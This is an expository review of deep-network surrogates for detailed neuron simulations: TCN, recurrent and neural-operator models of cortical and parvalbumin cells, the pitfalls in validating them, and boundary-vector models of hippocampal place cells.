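Beniaguev and colleagues then turned to a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron from the rat's cortex. The model has 639 compartments and 12 kinds of ion channel. Each compartment receives one excitatory and one inhibitory stream of spikes, for a total of 1,278 input channels. They varied the input rates from moment to moment to cover many situations, and the cell fired about once a second on average. They tried many deep and wide fully connected networks, but none fit well. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels reached an AUC of 0.9911 and explained 94.6 percent of the variance in the voltage between spikes.

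For comparison, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units scored 0.9769 on the same cell, a shortfall from a perfect 1 that is 2.6 times as large. Even the better network gives many false alarms. To turn probabilities into spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues set a cut-off at which 0.2 percent of silent milliseconds produce a false alarm. With 999 silent milliseconds a second, that makes about two false alarms for every real spike. Many of them may be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, which the count treats as errors, and the predicted and simulated spike trains did line up closely in time.

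Much of the difficulty comes from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse that let current into the cell when a signal arrives. This current lasts about 70 milliseconds, while the current through another type, AMPA receptors, fades in about 3. The NMDA current also depends on the local voltage, which other active synapses nearby can raise. An input's effect therefore depends on what its neighbours did over the preceding tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors, a plain MLP with one hidden layer of 128 units fitted the cell as well as the seven-layer network had fitted the full one, with an AUC of 0.9913 and 95.0 percent of the voltage variance explained. The weights for synapses on the farthest branches, near the surface of the cortex, fell almost to zero, so without NMDA receptors those inputs were of little use for predicting when the cell would fire.

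Beniaguev and colleagues conclude that NMDA receptors are the main source of the cell's complexity. Their result supports this, but removing the receptors eliminated both the interaction between neighbouring synapses and the 70-millisecond memory, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. They also had to raise the input rates to bring the cell back to one spike a second. A single hidden layer was adequate for the simplified cell, but a four-layer convolutional network did better, scoring 0.9959.

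The interaction between neighbouring synapses is easier to study on a small scale. Beniaguev and colleagues simulated a pyramidal cell from the mouse's visual cortex with nine NMDA synapses spread along one branch. An MLP with four hidden units fitted the voltage in the cell body. One of the hidden units responds most when the synapses are active in order from the tip of the branch inwards. Earlier experiments had found the same directional preference in real dendrites.

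They trained this small network on random input, then tested it on sequences in which each of the nine synapses was active exactly once, at intervals of five milliseconds. Only the order varied between trials. The network's predictions of the peak voltage correlated with the simulated peaks at 0.99, compared with 0.86 for an index that earlier researchers had devised to summarise the order of a sequence. Such sequences hardly ever occur by chance, so Beniaguev and colleagues call this out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning success on kinds of input that the training data did not contain. The sequences are only moderately new, however, because nine spikes in 40 milliseconds are well within the training range of 0 to 15 spikes per 100 milliseconds, and random input contains plenty of pairs and triplets in every order. The network had to combine familiar patterns in a new way, which is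 easier than responding to stronger or faster input than any it was trained on.

The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the large network for the layer 5 cell also generalised well to inputs far outside its training distribution. ELSC (2021), the research centre where the group works, concluded from this that the network had "captured fully the complexity of the neuron", but good predictions on new inputs are not enough to establish this.

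### Does the required depth measure complexity?

A neuron that needs a nine-layer network is not necessarily more complex than one that needs seven layers. Medical Xpress (2021) quotes Segev proposing to compare mouse and human neurons in this way, but the 2020 paper describes the size of the fitted network as an upper bound. Training may have missed a smaller network that works, and Beniaguev and colleagues searched only fully connected and convolutional designs. The published version gives the requirement as a range of five to eight layers.

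The upper bound is also loose in principle, because the theorem of Hornik and colleagues implies that a single hidden layer could suffice if it were wide enough. In Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, London accepts that a single, exponentially wider layer might eventually work, and says that how the number of layers relates to complexity "is not obvious". The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay points out in the same article that the work compares one model with another, and the real neuron may be more complex than either.

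A much smaller network soon fitted the same data. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the convolutional network was large because its design suited neurons badly. A convolutional network has to rebuild the effect of past inputs from the window at every moment, whereas a neuron simply carries its voltage and chemical state forward. Their network, the ELM neuron, has about 20 memory units that decay slowly:

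$$m_t = \kappa\, m_{t-1} + \lambda(1-\kappa)\,u_t, \qquad \kappa = e^{-\Delta t/\tau_m}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is one millisecond, $\lambda$ is a constant that allows fast updates, and each memory unit has its own trainable time constant $\tau_m$. An MLP with one hidden layer computes the update $u_t$ from the briefly smoothed input spikes and the previous memory state. A unit with a $\tau_m$ of 25 milliseconds keeps 96 percent of its value from one millisecond to the next.

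Beniaguev and colleagues proposed an AUC of 0.991 as good enough. To reach it, the convolutional network needed about ten million parameters, an ordinary LSTM 266,000 and the ELM neuron 53,000. Nearly all of the ELM neuron's parameters are weights from the 1,278 input channels to the 40 hidden units of its MLP. Spieler and colleagues therefore built a version that first sums the inputs along 45 virtual branches. This version needed only 8,000 parameters, and a still smaller one, with 5,329, scored 0.9915. The reduction depends on knowing the cell's anatomy. Neighbouring synapses are listed next to each other in the data, and accuracy fell when the groups ignored that order.

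At the same accuracy, the recurrent ELM neuron is about 190 times smaller than the convolutional network, and grouping the inputs by branch makes it more than a thousand times smaller. The ELM neuron has one hidden layer and the convolutional network has seven, but these counts can't be compared to judge how many layers the cell needs, because the ELM neuron applies its MLP again every millisecond to a memory shaped by its earlier outputs. Half a second of input therefore passes through 500 successive rounds of nonlinear processing.

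The number of memory units may be a better guide than the number of layers. When the data came from an integrate-and-fire neuron, one memory unit and a linear sum of inputs were enough, which matches how that neuron works. With two memory units, the ELM neuron fitted this neuron better than it fitted a variant whose threshold rises after each spike, which has an extra internal quantity to track. For the layer 5 cell, accuracy kept improving up to 10 to 20 units, and removing the MLP's hidden layer reduced it sharply. An integrate-and-fire neuron fitted directly to the layer 5 data reached only 0.912. Spieler and colleagues infer that an accurate surrogate needs several slowly decaying memories and strongly nonlinear mixing of inputs. They also state that the ELM neuron, unlike a biophysical model, cannot explain neural computation mechanistically, because its units don't correspond to particular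 channels or branches.

Members of the Hebrew University group have since stopped asking how deep a network must be. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, keep the network fixed at three convolutional layers of 128 channels and measure how badly it fits each neuron. Their index is

$$\text{FCI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big)$$

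which is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. Models of 12 human pyramidal cells averaged 0.38, and models of 12 rat cells 0.22. The total area of the dendrites alone accounted for 74 percent of the variation, and the gap between the species narrowed when they gave all the cells rat synapses. A fixed network removes the arbitrary cut-off for a good fit and the search over sizes.

It also makes the answer depend on one network design. A neuron with a long memory might score as complex because convolutional networks handle memory poorly, and an index built on the ELM neuron could rank the same cells differently. The details of the neuron model matter too. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, where the group released its trained networks, gives AUCs between 0.996 and 0.997 for a three-layer network on a simplified layer 5 cell with no active channels in its dendrites. The seven-layer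 network of 2020 scored lower on the full cell. The simulations may differ in other ways, but on this evidence active channels in the dendrites could contribute more to the cell's complexity than the experiment without NMDA receptors suggested.

### Networks that run on their own predictions

A surrogate that replaces neurons in a simulated circuit has to run for long stretches without correction. Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022) compared five designs under this condition in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*. Each network receives the last 64 milliseconds of synaptic input and of the neuron's voltage, and predicts the voltage one millisecond later. During a test, the network's own predictions replace the true voltage in its input, so every error becomes part of the next input.

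The circuit model was a single-compartment neuron simulated in the standard program NEURON. In one condition it could not fire, and in the other it had the sodium and potassium channels that produce spikes. The table gives the share of voltage variance that each network explained over 500 milliseconds of running unaided.

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Neuron that cannot fire | Neuron that fires |
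|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20,700 | 97.1% | 4.4% |
| One hidden layer with a sigmoid | 20,700 | 82% | 4.1% |
| MLP with ten hidden layers | 2.47 million | 84.0% | 4.4% |
| Convolutional | 364,000 | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| Convolutional with an LSTM | 1.95 million | 97.2% | 78.9% |

A linear network is almost sufficient while the neuron is silent. The sigmoid network had a slightly smaller error than the linear one when predicting a single step but did much worse when run on its own predictions, so one-step error is a poor guide to how a surrogate behaves in use. Once the neuron fires, four of the five networks settle on the average voltage and predict no spikes. Network size does not explain this failure, because the ten-layer MLP has more parameters than the network that succeeded. Oláh and colleagues conclude that only a network combining convolution and recurrence can represent the neuron's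 full range of activity.

Taken generally, that conclusion conflicts with the result of Beniaguev and colleagues, whose purely convolutional network predicted the spikes of a far more complicated cell. The convolutional design that failed here was partly modelled on theirs. However, the two groups set their networks different tasks. Beniaguev and colleagues gave the network separate outputs for the voltage and the probability of a spike, capped the voltage so that spikes did not dominate its error, and never fed predictions back. Oláh and colleagues wanted the complete shape of each spike from a single voltage output, which they trained mostly with the squared error. Under that measure, predicting a spike two milliseconds late adds about twice as much error as predicting no spike, because the network is wrong both when the true spike occurs and when the predicted one does. When the timing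 is uncertain, the network therefore minimizes its error by predicting something close to the average. This may be why four designs failed. If so, the choice of output matters as much as the choice of network.

Oláh and colleagues trained the successful network in stages. They started with recordings that had little or no input, moved on to activity just below threshold and added spikes last, mixing in earlier material so that the network would not forget it. On new input like that of the training data, 84 percent of the spikes it predicted matched a real one (precision), and it predicted 91 percent of the real spikes (recall). It remained accurate in a 25-second run.

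### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Oláh and colleagues hypothesized that if the network had "correctly learned the mechanistic operations of a neural cell", it should respond properly to input strengths and patterns that were absent from its training. These tests are therefore relevant to more than speed. However, concluding from proper responses that the network has learned those operations needs further argument.

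All excitatory inputs in the training data had the same strength, a conductance of 2.5 nanosiemens. Oláh and colleagues tested the network on strengths from 0.1 to 3.5 nanosiemens in 35 steps. The network's voltage response rose linearly until the neuron fired, as in NEURON, with a slope of 22.2 compared with 23.3 in NEURON. The network also summed pairs of inputs two to ten milliseconds apart much as NEURON did. Its firing threshold was −58.0 millivolts, compared with −56.6 in NEURON, a small error that makes the network fire too easily.

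A harder test combined new strengths with new timing. The network still caught 91 percent of the real spikes, but its precision fell from 84 percent on familiar input to 69 percent. Oláh and colleagues accurately describe the timing of the majority of spikes as correct, but the number of false spikes for every 100 real ones rose from 17 to roughly 40. The paper also leaves unclear how much the strengths changed. It gives their variance as 0.001 nanosiemens around a mean of 2.5. Taken literally, that means the strengths varied by about one percent, which is too little to explain the lower precision, so either the figure is a misprint or the new timing caused most of the drop.

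They also changed the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory inputs, which had been 8 to 3 in training. With twice as many excitatory as inhibitory inputs, a curve fitted to the network's firing rates matched NEURON's almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.996). With twice as many inhibitory as excitatory inputs, which is much further from the training ratio, the match was weaker but still good ($R^2$ of 0.9).

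Oláh and colleagues left the voltage dependence of NMDA receptors out of their surrogate's training data and then inserted it as a layer with a hand-written formula. With this layer, the surrogate reproduced the extra boost when two inputs arrive within 12 milliseconds of each other, and it fired at 12.39 hertz, against 12.42 in NEURON. Since the voltage dependence is what makes NMDA receptors difficult to model, the result shows that a trained network can work with an added equation but gives no evidence that it can learn one.

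The tests of input strength, timing and balance change the input but not the neuron, which is an input shift. The NMDA test also changed the neuron's response, but the inserted layer supplied the new rule. Oláh and colleagues also tested a change to the neuron without supplying the rule, so that the same input gives a different output, which is a mapping shift. They moved the voltage at which the neuron's potassium channels open by 10 millivolts, up or down. They did not expect a trained network to follow such a change unaided, since it has no input that represents the channel, so they froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones on new NEURON simulations. The retraining took ten minutes, compared with 12 to 24 hours for the original training. The retrained networks changed in the right direction. Above the resting voltage, the mean change was −0.40 millivolts for one shift and 0.35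 for the other, compared with −0.22 and 0.20 in NEURON. The effect was nearly twice as large as in NEURON, but the errors vary so much from point to point that the difference may not mean much.

The same design did less well on detailed cell models. For a layer 5 pyramidal cell with 200 synapses, its one-step predictions were nearly perfect, but when it ran unaided, only 68 percent of its spikes matched spikes in the NEURON simulation, and it reproduced only 67 percent of NEURON's spikes. Oláh and colleagues used 150 copies of this surrogate to study Rett syndrome, a developmental disorder, by varying how strongly and how often the cells excite one another. The study needed 2,500 runs, each of which took 21 seconds, compared with almost 55 hours for 150 unconnected cells in NEURON. They found that sparser connections make the network less prone to spontaneous bursts of firing. Each false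 spike excites other cells, so the surrogate may exaggerate how easily bursts begin. The comparison between dense and sparse connections is more reliable, because both used the same surrogate.

Some more recent surrogates keep part of the neuron's physics. Neural operators, which are networks that turn a whole input waveform into a whole voltage trace, still learn everything from data. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) keeps the equations of a single compartment and trains a network with hidden states to supply only the current that would arrive from the dendrites. The hybrid closely matched a detailed model of a hippocampal cell and ran up to ten times faster. This speedup is much smaller than the one Oláh and colleagues report, but a modeller could shift the neuron's potassium channels by editing an equation. The network might then need retraining, because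 the dendrites have channels of their own.

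## How is a surrogate's accuracy judged?

The same predictions from a surrogate can pass one test of accuracy and fail another. For example, one of the newest surrogates of single neurons predicts voltage to within 8 percent on cells absent from its training, but gets the number of spikes wrong by more than half. The two results differ partly because spikes have little effect on the usual voltage error. Whether such a network is good enough depends on its purpose.

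### Networks that turn a current into a voltage trace

A neural operator turns a whole input curve into a whole output curve, here an injected current into a voltage trace. Ghafourpour, Duruisseaux and colleagues (2025), in *NOBLE*, used a type called the Fourier neural operator. Each of its 12 layers splits the incoming curve $v$ into waves of different frequencies, multiplies 256 of these by trained weights $R$, and adds the waves up again:

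$$(\mathcal{K}v)(t)=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(R\cdot\mathcal{F}v\big)(t)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits the signal into frequencies. The layer then adds a weighted copy of $v$ and applies a nonlinear function. Because the weights are assigned to frequencies rather than time points, the network can train on coarsely sampled traces and run on finer ones. Every point of the output depends on the entire current, so the network requires no separate memory, but the whole current must be available in advance. In this form it could not replace a neuron in a simulated circuit, where the input at each moment depends on the other neurons' recent activity.

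The data came from 60 detailed models of one parvalbumin cell from the human cortex, 50 for training the network and 10 held out for testing it. The models share the cell's anatomy but differ in their ion channels. An evolutionary search found them by keeping the settings that best matched recordings. This search takes about 600,000 processor-core hours per neuron. Each model always responds the same way to a given current, but together the 60 imitate how a real neuron's response varies across repeats of a stimulus.

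One network stands in for all of these models, so it needs an input that identifies the model to imitate. The channel settings are a poor choice, because tiny changes in them can drastically alter the model's behaviour. Ghafourpour and colleagues instead used the curve that relates firing rate to injected current. From it they took the threshold current, which is the smallest that makes the model fire, and the slope at that point. They turned each of these features $p$ into a pair of waves, $\sin(\pi p t)$ and $\cos(\pi p t)$, which the network receives as extra inputs alongside the current. Models with similar thresholds and slopes then have similar inputs, and the network can also produce traces for thresholds and slopes between those of its training models.

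The 2026 extension by Ghafourpour and colleagues covers a whole cell type with one network, trained on 427,500 traces from 810 models of 16 parvalbumin cells. Threshold and slope no longer identify a model here, since models of different cells can share both and still behave differently. The network therefore receives six features: the threshold current, the number of spikes, the first interval between spikes, the depth of the dip after a spike, the average spike height and the resting voltage. Changing from two features to six reduced the error in the spike intervals from 50.53 to 16.97 percent, but reduced the voltage error only from 2.00 to 1.73 percent.

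### How a silent network can score well

The voltage error in these papers is the size of the mismatch divided by the size of the true trace:

$$E=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat V_t-V_t)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_t V_t^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts for half a second, apart from ten spikes, each half a millisecond long and 80 millivolts high. A network that predicts a flat line at −70 millivolts misses every spike, but its relative L2 error is only about 11 percent, because the spikes fill just one percent of the time and the denominator includes the 70 millivolts at every moment of rest. A network that predicts all ten spikes with the right shape but one millisecond late has a larger error, about 16 percent, because each late spike counts as both a missed spike and a false one. Explained variance would correctly give the flat line a score near zero, but it would score the late spikes even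 lower.

Both effects appear in Ghafourpour and colleagues' 2026 results for parvalbumin cells. Missed firing is the share of firing responses for which the network predicts no spikes, and the interval error is the error in the reciprocals of the intervals between spikes.

| Comparison | Voltage error | Interval error | Spike-count error | Missed firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New currents, models used in training | 1.73% | 16.97% | 19.27% | 1.87% |
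| The same, near the firing threshold only | 0.55% | 28.05% | 13.11% | 9.26% |
| New models of cells used in training | 13.72% | 3.76% | 11.65% | 3.98% |
| Two cells left out of training | 7.87% | 75.29% | 52.96% | 0.55% |
| Network without the six features | 8.01% | none | none | 100% |
| Recordings of different cells, compared with each other | 8.34% | 107.26% | 108.49% | 9.23% |
| Repeated recordings of one cell | 4.43% | 23.16% | 46.62% | 20.00% |

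The network without the six features never fires, yet its voltage error is about the same as the full network's error on the two unseen cells. The errors were measured on different test traces, so the comparison is rough, but an 8 percent voltage error is little evidence that a network reproduces spikes. Voltage error is lowest near the firing threshold, even though missed firing is highest there, because most traces stay close to rest and one or two missing spikes add little to the total error.

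The pattern reverses for new models of familiar cells, where the voltage error is the largest in the table and the interval error is the smallest. Ghafourpour and colleagues explain that one displaced spike shifts those after it, so the voltages no longer match point by point but the rhythm is preserved. The interval error is even lower than for models the network trained on, probably by chance, since the ten new models come from only two cells. Errors differ greatly between cells, and for one neuron examined separately in the paper, the interval error was 0.55 percent.

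For unseen cells, the shared network predicts roughly the right voltage level and rarely misses firing altogether, but it adds spikes to some silent responses (4.01 percent of cases, against none for familiar models) and gets the number and spacing of spikes wrong in the rest. Its error on spike counts was at least 53 percent, even though one of its six inputs is the new cell's own spike count under a strong current.

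Ghafourpour and colleagues count it in the network's favour that its voltage error on unseen cells is below 8.34 percent, the typical difference between recordings of different parvalbumin cells. This is a weak standard, because a modeller could do about as well by using a recording of another cell as the prediction. The network improves on that strategy more when predicting spikes, with errors of 75 and 53 percent compared with 107 and 108 percent. These spike predictions are still poor in absolute terms, but they add the most information about a new cell.

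Voltage error can also mislead modellers when they choose a training set. For the 2025 network, Ghafourpour and colleagues cut the number of training models from 50 to 20, kept the number of traces the same, and tested on ten held-out models. The voltage error fell slightly, from 11.7 to 10.6 percent, but the spike-count error rose from 9.2 to 45 percent.

### When one stimulus has two correct responses

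Near the firing threshold, the same current makes some of the 60 models of a cell fire but not others. In *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology*, Schofield, Ghafourpour and colleagues tested the released 2025 network on one such current, 0.02 nanoamperes, and the network produced no spikes for any model.

A likely reason is the way the network trains. Suppose that at some instant a fraction $q$ of the possible responses are in mid-spike at +20 millivolts and the rest are at −60. The single prediction $v$ with the lowest expected squared error is the mean:

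$$v = 20q-60(1-q)=80q-60$$

If half the responses spiked at exactly the same time, $v$ would be −20 millivolts at that moment, a voltage that no response has. Real spikes do not line up, and with 5 percent of the responses in mid-spike at any instant, the best prediction is −56, a faint bump. The 2025 network was trained on a version of the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, but this raises the best prediction only to about −38. The standard analysis software counts a spike when the voltage passes −20, so it would count none.

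This account fits the networks without identifying features well, since every current has dozens of correct responses for them and they never fire. It is less complete for the full 2025 network, which receives each model's threshold current and so has most of the information needed to predict whether that model fires. That network may still lack the information to predict exactly when the first spike comes, and averaging over uncertain times flattens a spike just as averaging over firing and silence does. Schofield and colleagues offer the training error only as one possible explanation, and they did not test the 2026 network, whose training puts extra weight on spikes.

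Their own network is a generative model, which returns a different trace each time it runs. They trained it with a method called flow matching. Training starts from a trace of pure noise $X_0$ and a simulated voltage trace $X_1$, and mixes them in proportion $s$:

$$X_s=(1-s)X_0+sX_1$$

The network receives the mixture, the current and $s$, and learns to predict the direction from noise to data, $X_1-X_0$. To generate a response, the program draws new noise and follows the predicted directions in 20 small steps. The training error is still a squared error, so the network still learns an average, but of directions rather than voltages. At the start, the trace is noise and could still become either a spike or silence, so the average direction leads between them. As the trace moves, its random starting point pushes it towards one outcome, and from then on the average covers only the responses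 compatible with the trace so far. Some runs therefore end in a proper spike and others in proper silence.

For the parvalbumin cell, the share of generated traces with spikes closely matches the simulations across currents. The Wasserstein distance between the generated and simulated distributions of firing rates is 0.33 hertz on average and 0.78 hertz near threshold. This distance measures how far the values of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. The method was less accurate for a cell of another inhibitory type, VIP, where the average distance was 2.26 hertz. At 0.28 nanoamperes, some of the VIP models keep firing and others nearly stop. The generated spike counts fall into the same two groups, a distinction that the 2025 network blurred.

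Comparing distributions tests something different from comparing traces. The network receives only the current, so it can produce a realistic mix of responses but cannot predict how one particular cell model will respond. The responses in the mix come from different fitted models, and Schofield and colleagues point out that their variation reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters, not the true variation between repeated trials. Each trace takes 40 evaluations of the network, which is at most 42 times faster than the simulator, compared with 4,200 times for the 2025 network.

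Schofield and colleagues then tested the network on currents that varied over time. It had been trained only on step currents, which switch on, stay constant and switch off. It put spikes in the right regions but blurred the intervals between spikes. They attribute this to its convolutions, which treat each short stretch of current that looks like a step as a step, without coordinating the stretches. The intervals were even worse for currents that oscillated faster than 40 hertz.

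They trained a second network of the same design on random sums of sine waves, steps, ramps and oscillations of rising frequency. Each sum included at least one ramp, so none was a pure step. On pure steps, this network did nearly as well as the one trained on them. Its average distance in firing rate was 0.38 hertz, compared with 0.33 for the step-trained network, and near threshold the distances were 0.96 and 0.78 hertz. The test was easier than it sounds because steps were among the components of the training inputs. For the unfamiliar time-varying currents, most of the evidence is a visual comparison of traces.

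### Checks to look for in a validation

A surrogate's score means little without a simple baseline. Predicting silence or the average response, fitting a linear model, or reusing another cell's recording takes little or no computation, and each comes close to a sophisticated network on some measure. For the layer 5 cell that Oláh and colleagues modelled, the surrogate's one-step predictions correlated with the simulation at 0.999. But the network's inputs included the voltage one millisecond earlier, and repeating that value would also correlate strongly with the simulation for most of the trace.

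Speed must also be measured against a fair baseline. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles claiming that networks outperformed standard solvers for the equations of fluids and related problems. They found the comparison unfair in 60. The two rules they propose are to compare at equal accuracy or equal running time, and to compare with an efficient solver. A surrogate that is less accurate than its simulator should therefore be timed against the simulator run at coarser settings. The 4,200-fold figure for the 2025 neuron network does not clearly follow either rule, since it compares a network computing 1,000 traces at a time on a graphics card with a simulator computing one at a time on an ordinary processor. One trace at a time, the network is still 230 times faster.

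The test data should not be used to train or choose the network, but Liu and colleagues chose their network's size by its test error. The test data should also be independent of the training data, which random selection does not ensure. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) trained an MLP to replace one calculation in a simulation of a collapsing star. Successive states of the star are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. On such a split, the network explained 87 to 94 percent of the variance in the change of energy and similar quantities. On a separate run of the simulation, it explained 6 to 32 percent of the variance in the energy change.

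The data held out of training determine what a test can show. Testing on new currents shows whether the surrogate can interpolate between the stimuli it was trained on, and testing on new cells shows whether it works for other cells of the same type. The number of independent cases matters more than the number of traces. The test on unseen parvalbumin cells used 60,000 traces, but they came from two cells, and a third cell could have given quite different errors.

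The measure should match the intended use. A modeller who uses predicted spikes to drive other neurons needs their number and timing to be accurate, while one who studies responses below threshold can rely on the voltage error. For place cells, Liu and colleagues scored how similar the predicted and true activity maps look, and whether a decoder could recover the animal's position from the predictions. These two scores can also disagree. Errors should also be broken down by input strength. The 1.87 percent rate of missed firing combines 9.26 percent near threshold with at most 0.02 percent at stronger currents, and a neuron that receives balanced excitation and inhibition may spend much of its time near threshold.

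The surrogate's error can also be compared with the circuit model's own error against recordings. For the voltage of parvalbumin cells, the surrogate differed from the circuit model by 1.73 percent, and the circuit model differed from the recordings by 12.97 percent. If both are fractions of about the same total, the surrogate must differ from the recordings by between roughly 11.2 and 14.7 percent, so replacing the simulator loses little realism by this measure. In the 2025 paper, Ghafourpour and colleagues stop tuning once the surrogate's error is as large as the simulator's, because they argue that a closer fit would only reproduce the simulator's faults. That is sensible if the goal is realistic traces, but a surrogate used to learn about the circuit model needs to reproduce those faults, so its error should be as small as possible.

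Comparing a surrogate with its simulator can also overstate the surrogate's error. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025) shows that networks trained on a crude solver can, in some conditions, come closer to a precise solver than the crude one does. Part of their measured difference from the crude solver is then an improvement. Detecting this requires a better reference, which for neurons means more recordings of each cell than the one or two available here.

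A surrogate that will run on its own predictions should be tested that way before anyone relies on it. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) recommends judging such networks by how fast their errors grow over a run, since the growth matters more than the size of any single error. In the collapsing star simulation, for example, the network explained 98 percent of the variance in one key quantity for single steps, but the live simulation crashed after two steps. Much of the problem came from predicting the energy of the matter, where the network's error was typically thousands of times larger than the true change per step. When Thümmler and Kuroda calculated the energy from other outputs instead, the simulation ran for 102 steps.

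They also compared 14 networks and found that, among networks of the same type, single-step error did not predict how long the simulation would survive. Measuring survival also takes more than one training run. Their best version lasted 2,625 steps, but when they trained the same design five more times from different random starting weights, it lasted between 666 and 1,862 steps.

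## What happened when a place-cell surrogate was put into changed rooms?

Liu and colleagues trained their place-cell surrogate in one simulated square room, then ran it without further training in ten rooms with different dimensions or added barriers. They call the underlying circuit model "empirically supported". Most of the support comes from recordings in rats, and it covers some parts of the model much better than others.

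### Place cells and the walls around them

Place cells are in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. The part of a room where a cell fires is called its place field. In an open room, the cell fires there whichever way the animal is facing.

In 1996 John O'Keefe and Neil Burgess found a clue to what fixes a field's position when they recorded from the same cells in four rectangular boxes of different sizes. They expected the cells to "remap", or switch to unrelated fields, once the box had changed enough. Instead, most fields stayed in predictable places, and some stretched when the box did. Lever (2026), in *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum*, recalls that O'Keefe described the paper as showing what you can learn from "an interesting failure".

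Burgess explained the pattern by treating each field as the sum of a few responses, each strongest at a certain distance from one wall, with a cut-off below which the cell stays silent. He and his colleagues later assigned these responses to hypothetical neurons called boundary vector cells, which fire when a wall lies at a particular distance and compass direction from the animal, such as to the east, whichever way the animal is facing.

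### From walls to firing rates

The model turns the shape of a room into firing rates in three steps. Burgess and Hartley (2001), in *Orientational and geometric determinants*, give the equations. Boundary cell $i$ has a preferred distance $d_i$ and a preferred direction $\phi_i$. Its response to a piece of wall at distance $r$ in direction $\theta$ is a product of two bell curves:

$$g_i(r,\theta)=\frac{e^{-(r-d_i)^2/2\sigma_{\text{rad}}^2}}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_{\text{rad}}^2}}\cdot\frac{e^{-(\theta-\phi_i)^2/2\sigma_{\text{ang}}^2}}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_{\text{ang}}^2}}$$

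The angular width $\sigma_{\text{ang}}$ is 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, for every cell. The distance width grows with the cell's preferred distance $d_i$, as $\sigma_{\text{rad}}=12.2\,(1+d_i/183)$ centimetres. It is 15.5 centimetres for a cell with a preferred distance of 50 centimetres and 24.4 centimetres for one with a preferred distance of 183 centimetres.

The second step adds up the response over all the walls visible from the animal's position $x$:

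$$f_i(x)=\int_0^{2\pi} g_i\big(r(x,\theta),\theta\big)\,d\theta$$

Here $r(x,\theta)$ is the distance to the nearest boundary in direction $\theta$, so a barrier hides any wall behind it. A cell that prefers a wall 50 centimetres to the east fires at its peak rate along a strip 50 centimetres from the east wall. When the animal is 80 centimetres from that wall, the cell fires at about 13 percent of its peak rate.

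The third step is the place cell's rule:

$$F_j(x)=\Big[A\sum_i w_{ij}f_i(x)-T\Big]_+$$

This is the rate model's rule, where $w_{ij}$ are the connection strengths, $T$ is the threshold, and $A$ is a scaling constant in front of the sum. Burgess and Hartley gave all connections the same strength, while the version Liu and colleagues used has a separate weight for each connection.

Suppose a place cell has two inputs, one for a wall 50 centimetres to the west and one for a wall 50 centimetres to the south. Each contributes 1 at its peak, and the cell fires when their sum exceeds 1.2. Along most of the west wall only one input is active, so the sum stays at 1 and the cell is silent. Near the south-west corner, about 50 centimetres from both walls, the sum approaches 2 and the cell fires. Moving the east wall does not move this field. If the cell instead had inputs for the east and west walls,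 moving those walls apart would separate the two responses and stretch the field, as in the 1996 recordings.

Adding a barrier in the middle of the room, running north from the south wall, creates a second spot, just east of the barrier, with boundaries 50 centimetres to the west and south. The model therefore gives the cell a second field there.

### How well the model describes rats

The boundary-cell model can predict how a real place cell will fire in a room where nobody has recorded it. Burgess and Hartley show a place cell recorded in four rooms of different shape or orientation. They chose the four boundary cells that best reproduced its fields, then used them to predict its firing in three new rooms. The predictions agreed well with the recordings, judged by eye. Liu and colleagues later gave their network a similar test, but compared its predictions with the model's firing instead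 of a rat's.

When the model was proposed, nobody had observed a boundary vector cell. Lever, Burton and colleagues (2009), in *Boundary Vector Cells in the Subiculum of the Hippocampal Formation*, reported 36 of them in six rats, in a region next to the hippocampus proper. They estimate that such cells make up at most 24 percent of the neurons there. The 24 cells they tested in further environments generally kept their preferred distance and direction in a square box, in a cylinder and on a platform with a drop instead of walls. When they inserted a barrier for three cells or pulled two platforms apart to make a new edge, the cells gained a second field where the model predicts one. Stewart, Jeewajee and colleagues (2014), in *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum*, found that most cells with fields near the edge of a room gained a second field in the same way.

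Lever and colleagues compared the activity maps of place cells across rooms, using a correlation that is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.80 between two sessions in the same square box, but 0.05 between the square box and the cylinder, which also differed in material and surroundings. The cells had remapped, which nothing in the model's equations would produce. Even when rooms differ only in shape, the similarity between maps is temporary. *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (Burgess, 2025) describes place cells that at first had similar fields in a square and a circle but slowly remapped over days of recording.

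Extra place fields next to a barrier also fade with time. Barry and Burgess (2007), in *Learning in a geometric model of place cell firing*, reproduced this by letting the connections between boundary cells and place cells change with experience. Liu and colleagues kept these connections fixed in their experiment, so the model describes a rat that has only recently encountered the changed room.

The tuning of real boundary cells is also less fixed than in the model's equations. *Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields* (Muessig, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) reports 187 of these cells in adult rats. Their preferred directions clustered around the directions of the four walls in a square room but were spread evenly in a circular one. Inserting a barrier also suppressed firing on its opposite side. In the model, $g_i$ is never negative, so a barrier can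 reduce a boundary cell's firing only by hiding a wall that the cell was responding to. Lever describes another type of neuron, the boundary-off cell, which falls silent when a boundary is at a particular distance and direction.

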